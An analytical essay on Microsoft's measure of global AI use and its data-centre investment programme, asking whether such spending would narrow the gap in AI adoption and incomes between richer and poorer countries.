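The data could show things that AI User Share leaves out. GitHub activity shows where people write software, and Azure records could show where companies build AI into their own products. This would fit the World Bank's interests, since its *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* stresses that countries differ sharply in how well they can turn access to AI into productivity, jobs and better public services, which a count of users cannot measure.

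But GitHub activity is becoming harder to interpret. Microsoft says in its May report that code proposals associated with AI agents rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. One programmer using several agents can now produce as much activity as a small company, so a rise in a country's code uploads no longer means that more of its people are programming.

Azure data cover only Microsoft's customers. A country whose companies rent computing power from Alibaba, or run free Chinese models on their own machines, would appear to be behind even if those companies used AI heavily. To correct for this, the World Bank would need similar data from Amazon, Google and the Chinese cloud companies. GitHub and Azure data would also reveal little about ordinary people who use AI on their phones, the biggest gap in Microsoft's data.

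### A seller measuring demand for its product

Microsoft has a commercial interest in the divide looking urgent, because it sells AI and data centres. It uses its own figures to argue that governments should help create demand for both.

Microsoft has made several choices that favour the more alarming reading. It rounds 1.75 up to "roughly twice" and describes growth in percentage points as speed, which makes almost equal growth rates look very different. Its January report has "A Widening Digital Divide" in its title but does not mention that the ratio had stayed the same.

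There is also good evidence that Microsoft isn't just choosing figures that suit it. It could have made the divide look far larger by using ChatGPT traffic, as the World Bank did. Its reports describe the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, and rank the United States only 21st, which are unflattering findings for an American AI company. Microsoft publishes its method and country figures for download. In *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), it concedes that "no single metric is perfect" and promises to add others.

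Outsiders can check Microsoft's arithmetic, but they cannot repeat the most important step without the Windows data behind it. Household surveys would be the best independent test, because they can include people who use only a phone and people who are not online. The World Bank's Global Findex survey already asks adults in about 140 economies about their phones and internet use. Adding a question about whether they had used an AI assistant in the past three months would give the index a figure from a source that does not sell AI.

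## Would spending of this kind narrow the gap?

Spending like Microsoft's would probably narrow the gap in AI use a little, with much of the effect coming from the cheaper parts of the programme. About four fifths of the base-year money went on data centres, but people can use a chatbot without one nearby. Internet access and free models seem to matter more. Wider use is even less certain to help poorer countries catch up in income, because rich countries are using AI too and may gain more from it.

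Microsoft argues that money for data centres, skills and languages leads more people to use AI, and that wider use makes poorer economies grow faster. Smith and Crampton are careful about the second claim, writing of "a real prospect for catch-up economic growth" if people use AI widely and well. Either claim could turn out to be wrong. A country's new data centres might mostly serve foreign banks, or millions of its people might use chatbots and earn no more than before.

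### Does Lusaka need a data centre?

Someone in Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, who uses an AI model running in Europe would hardly notice the difference in speed if the data centre were nearby. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip over a 12,000-kilometre cable route would take 0.12 seconds, or perhaps 0.2 with delays from the equipment along the way. The model then needs several seconds to write its answer, wherever it runs.

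Distance matters more in live conversation, where a pause of a few tenths of a second feels awkward. It also slows down software that has to wait for each answer before sending the next request. If distance adds 0.2 seconds to each request, a program that makes 50 of them in a row loses ten seconds.

Organisations gain the most from a local data centre. A bank that must keep its records in the country cannot send them to Europe, however fast the cable is. With a data centre at home, the bank could use AI to check payments for fraud, and a health ministry could use it to sort patients' records. Many people would then benefit from AI without opening a chatbot. Microsoft uses its AI User Share to show the need for its programme, but that measure counts visits to 19 AI services, so it leaves out much of what the data centres are likely to achieve.

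More computing power also helps users everywhere, since Microsoft cannot meet current demand. In a shortage, companies might limit their free chatbots, which would hurt people who cannot pay. But a data centre in Norway would ease the shortage as much as one in India.

Microsoft's country figures allow a rough test. Chile and Malaysia got their first Microsoft cloud regions around the middle of 2025. According to Microsoft's January report, AI use in Chile grew by 6% between the first and second halves of that year, compared with 8 to 10% in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay, 6% in Bolivia and 5% in Ecuador. Malaysia's use grew by 8%, compared with 7% in the Philippines, 11% in Vietnam and 18% in Thailand.

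The new regions had no visible effect over six months on the number of people using AI. Companies may take years to move their systems, so this is weak evidence against a later effect.

### What the neighbours get

Data centres can also help a country through jobs and taxes. The best studies of these local effects come from the United States, and their estimates of the size vary.

Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a large data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. Companies choose places that are already growing, so comparing them with similar places where projects were cancelled helps separate the effect of the data centre from existing growth. In the decade after a first large data centre opened, employment in data processing rose by 56%, but few people work in data processing, and the total gain in a typical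 county was roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change and house prices rose by 2 to 5%. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, though the findings are not very favourable to them.

Yue and Zeng found much larger effects. According to Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, employment in the host county rises by about 3.5% and wages by 5%. In a county with 50,000 jobs, a 3.5% rise would be 1,750 jobs, about ten times the Brookings estimate. The researchers' article in the Athens Independent, *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, puts the employment gain at only 0.9% in the first three years. They compared counties with data centres to similar counties without them. If the host counties were already likely to grow faster for reasons the comparison missed, the estimates would include growth that the data centres didn't cause.

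Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to solve this problem in another way. To predict where data centres would grow, they used two older features of each county: its distance from a long-haul fibre connection and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. They combined these with growth in data centre revenue abroad, which an American county could not have caused. Between 1995 and 2020, data centres brought more jobs and businesses, but also higher house and electricity prices.

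The effect of data centres on electricity prices is disputed. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) finds that American data centres lowered household prices, with the effect growing over time. A large new customer lowers everyone's share of the cost of existing power lines, but prices can rise if the power company has to build new plants to supply it. A rise is more likely in a country like Kenya, which has little spare power.

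One estimate of jobs in Brazil is more optimistic. According to *Data Centers* (2026), a consulting arm of the Getulio Vargas Foundation calculated that a 100-megawatt AI data centre would cost about 25 billion reais and support about 12,560 jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones. That is about 13 million reais ($2.5 million) per permanent job. A data centre company helped commission the study.

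The Brazilian method also tends to give larger numbers. It traces spending from the data centre to its suppliers and estimates how many people they employ. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains that such models can also add the jobs created when workers spend their wages, so the totals can be far higher than a count of people working on the site. Most of these models do not account for whether those people would have had other jobs anyway.

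Local gains in poorer countries may also be smaller because India and Kenya import their processors. If short-lived equipment accounts for two thirds of the cost of a $1 billion data centre, the same share as in Microsoft's overall spending, about $670 million could leave the country almost at once.

Taxes from data centres could be worth more than the jobs, but governments often waive them. Virginia's sales-tax exemption for data centres cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025. Brookings reports that big cloud companies choose sites for their power, land and fibre, and that state incentives make up only about 2% of construction investment in the counties where they build. A government that offers Microsoft a generous tax break may be giving up revenue for an investment it would have got anyway.

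### Access, prices and free models

Microsoft blames the divide on limited electricity, internet access and digital skills. Far more people in the South lack internet access than lack electricity, which reaches 88.9% of people there and 98.1% in the North.

If internet access in the South had matched the North's level and the newly connected people had been as likely to use AI as those already online, AI use in the South would have been 21.1% in early 2026 instead of 15.4%. The gap with the North would have been 6.4 percentage points instead of 12.1. If the new internet users had been only half as likely to use AI, the gap would still have shrunk to 9.2 points. This is a rough calculation, but a data centre seems unlikely to narrow the gap as much.

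Cheap data alone is not enough to narrow the gap. Indians pay about 9.2 cents per gigabyte, among the lowest prices in the world, and use an average of 21 gigabytes a month, according to *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption*, so they spend less than $2 a month on data. Yet India's AI User Share was only 15.7% in the second half of 2025. The country has 730 million smartphones for more than 1.45 billion people, so the price of a phone may be a bigger obstacle than the price of data.

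AI companies have also given Indians free subscriptions. In July 2025, the telecoms company Airtel began offering its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search service. That autumn Google offered Jio's customers 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan, and OpenAI offered Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan.

Microsoft's figures show no clear effect from these offers. AI use in India grew by about 10% from the first half of 2025 to the second, about the same as in Brazil and Argentina. This may be because two of the three offers came late in the year, and because Microsoft does not track use on phones, where most people would have used them. Another, simpler explanation is that anyone with a phone and a connection could already use a basic chatbot for free, so a free subscription mostly gives existing users a better one.

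Falling model prices similarly make little difference to people who already pay nothing, but they greatly help a nonprofit that pays for every question its users ask. If a nonprofit pays $1 million a year for the model behind its farming app and prices fall by 90%, it needs to raise only $100,000.

### The DeepSeek effect

The sharpest rise in AI use followed DeepSeek's launch of a free model in January 2025. *Measuring AI Diffusion* reports that the share of working-age people using AI in China then rose from 8% to 20% by mid-2025, while the American share stayed at about 25%. China's increase amounts to nearly 120 million people. The Global South gained only about 3 percentage points in the following year.

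DeepSeek's chatbot was free, worked well in Chinese and, unlike ChatGPT, was legal to use in China. Many people there already had a computer or phone and a good connection but lacked a chatbot they wanted to use.

The true increase was probably smaller. Microsoft's list of AI services omits Doubao, ByteDance's very popular Chinese chatbot, so Microsoft would have counted someone who switched from Doubao to DeepSeek as a new AI user. Microsoft's later report also puts the Chinese share at only 16.3% for the second half of 2025. Either some of the new users stopped using the listed services or Microsoft calculated the two figures differently.

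DeepSeek has not had the same effect in Africa, although it is unusually popular there. Microsoft says that the chatbot needs no credit card and that DeepSeek and Huawei have promoted it through partnerships with telecoms companies. But AI use in Kenya rose only from 7.8% in the first half of 2025 to 8.1% in the second. A free model seems to help most where people are already online.

Use also rose quickly in South Korea, where a new data centre was not the obvious cause. Microsoft credits better Korean-language models, government policy and a craze in April 2025 for turning photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. A company would struggle to create such a craze by spending money.

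### What Jordan and Costa Rica can prove

Microsoft ranked Jordan and Costa Rica among the top 30 countries for AI use in 2025, although neither has a Microsoft country pledge. The table compares them with some richer and larger countries, using income figures from Microsoft's technical paper.

| Country | Income per person | AI User Share, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | $4,456 | 27.0% |
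| Costa Rica | $16,942 | 26.5% |
| Japan | $33,767 | 19.1% |
| Kuwait | $33,730 | 19.1% |
| China | $12,614 | 16.3% |
| India | $2,481 | 15.7% |

Jordan was only slightly behind the United States, at 28.3%. The United States and China together have 86% of the world's data centre capacity, according to Microsoft, but they ranked well below many countries in AI use that have far less capacity. So a country can reach high AI use without a large data centre industry, and having one does not guarantee high use.

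Microsoft makes the same point, citing the UAE, Singapore, Norway and Ireland as proof that use can spread quickly "even without frontier-level model development or data centers". Its examples are worse because Ireland and Singapore are among the world's best-known places to build data centres, and Microsoft is spending billions of dollars on data centres in the UAE.

The comparisons cannot show what would happen if Jordan got a large data centre, because countries differ in too many other ways. Jordan and Egypt share a language and have fairly similar incomes, but only 13.4% of working-age Egyptians use AI. Jordan has better internet access, which explains part of the difference. But Microsoft's technical paper puts AI use even among people online at 27% in Jordan and 17% in Egypt. The rest of the difference could come from education, the kinds of jobs people do, or errors in the estimates.

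### From wider use to higher incomes

Incomes would not necessarily converge even if people in the South used AI as much as people in the North. Suppose AI makes each person who uses it 10% more productive. At the second-quarter shares for AI use that IT之家 reported, 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, output would rise by 2.9% in the North and 1.6% in the South, widening the gap slightly. If the South caught up in AI use, both would gain 2.9%, and the relative income gap would be the same as before AI.

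AI can produce catch-up growth only if the South gains more from it than the North does. That could happen, since a chatbot that gives decent medical advice is more useful in a district with one doctor than in a city with hundreds. The Nigerian students who studied English with Copilot also learned a great deal in six weeks.

But rich countries have advantages too. More of their people work in offices, where AI can already do many tasks, while poorer countries have more farmers and street traders. Companies in rich countries also have the money and staff to reorganise around AI. Some people in poorer countries do work that AI may replace, such as answering calls or writing routine software for foreign clients. Part of the income from AI there will also go abroad to the companies that own the models and data centres.

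In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund used a model of the world economy in which each country's gain depends on how much of its work AI affects, how well prepared it is, and how easily it can get the technology. They estimate that the boost to growth in advanced economies could be more than twice as large as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would reduce the gap but probably not close it.

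That result casts doubt on Smith's hope, because Microsoft's programme is supposed to improve preparation and access. But the estimate comes from a model, and it could be too pessimistic if AI became good and cheap enough that a country needed little preparation to use it.

The UN Development Programme reached a similar conclusion about Asia and the Pacific in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025). It warns that AI could reverse a long period in which poorer countries were catching up, but also estimates that AI could add around two percentage points to the region's yearly growth. A poor country can gain a lot and still fall further behind. If AI added 1 percentage point a year to growth in rich countries and half a point in poor ones, people in the poor countries would be about 10% richer after 20 years than without AI, but the ratio of rich to poor incomes would also be about 10% higher.

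A trial in Kenya suggests that access to AI does not automatically raise incomes. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), gave some of 640 small-business owners an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. After several months, the AI had made no difference on average. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while those doing badly did about 8% worse.

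The struggling owners may have asked about harder problems or chosen worse advice to follow. The adviser used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, so a new trial could turn out better. Still, the result is a good reason to measure profits as well as the number of users.

### Microsoft's best reply

Microsoft could reply that it is unfair to judge the programme by testing each part separately, because the parts only work together. Smith and Crampton write that data centres, connectivity and electricity are "only part of the digital infrastructure a nation needs", and that skills matter just as much. A trained civil servant cannot use AI on tax records if the law requires the records to stay in the country and the country has no suitable data centre.

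Results could also take a long time, so early assessments could badly underestimate them. American factories had electric motors by the 1890s, but the big productivity gains came mostly in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

These are good arguments, but they also raise a problem for Microsoft. If the parts depend on each other, an extra dollar does the most good when spent on the scarcest one, which in Zambia is internet access. A slow payoff is also a bigger problem for AI than for electricity. A factory building is still useful if its owners take 20 years to learn how to use it, but AI processors may be out of date in six. It would make more sense to teach people and connect them to the internet first, then add processors as demand grows.

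Microsoft probably could not move the data centre money to schools and villages, because it expects to earn that money back from customers. If it cancelled a $1 billion data centre, it would most likely build another elsewhere. The data centres may therefore be worth having even if they are an inefficient way to spread AI.

Researchers could get better evidence by copying the Brookings method and comparing countries where a cloud region opened with countries where a planned one stalled, as Kenya's did. They would need surveys of companies and public services as well as counts of chatbot users. If businesses in Chile and Malaysia were using AI much more than similar businesses in neighbouring countries by 2028, that would be good evidence that the data centres had increased AI use. To test whether training and internet access work better together, Microsoft could choose some districts by lottery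 to receive training, some to receive internet access, and some to receive both.

Trials can show within a year or two whether farmers, shopkeepers and clinics do better with AI. It will take many years of growth figures to show whether whole countries are catching up in income, and even then economists will have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.
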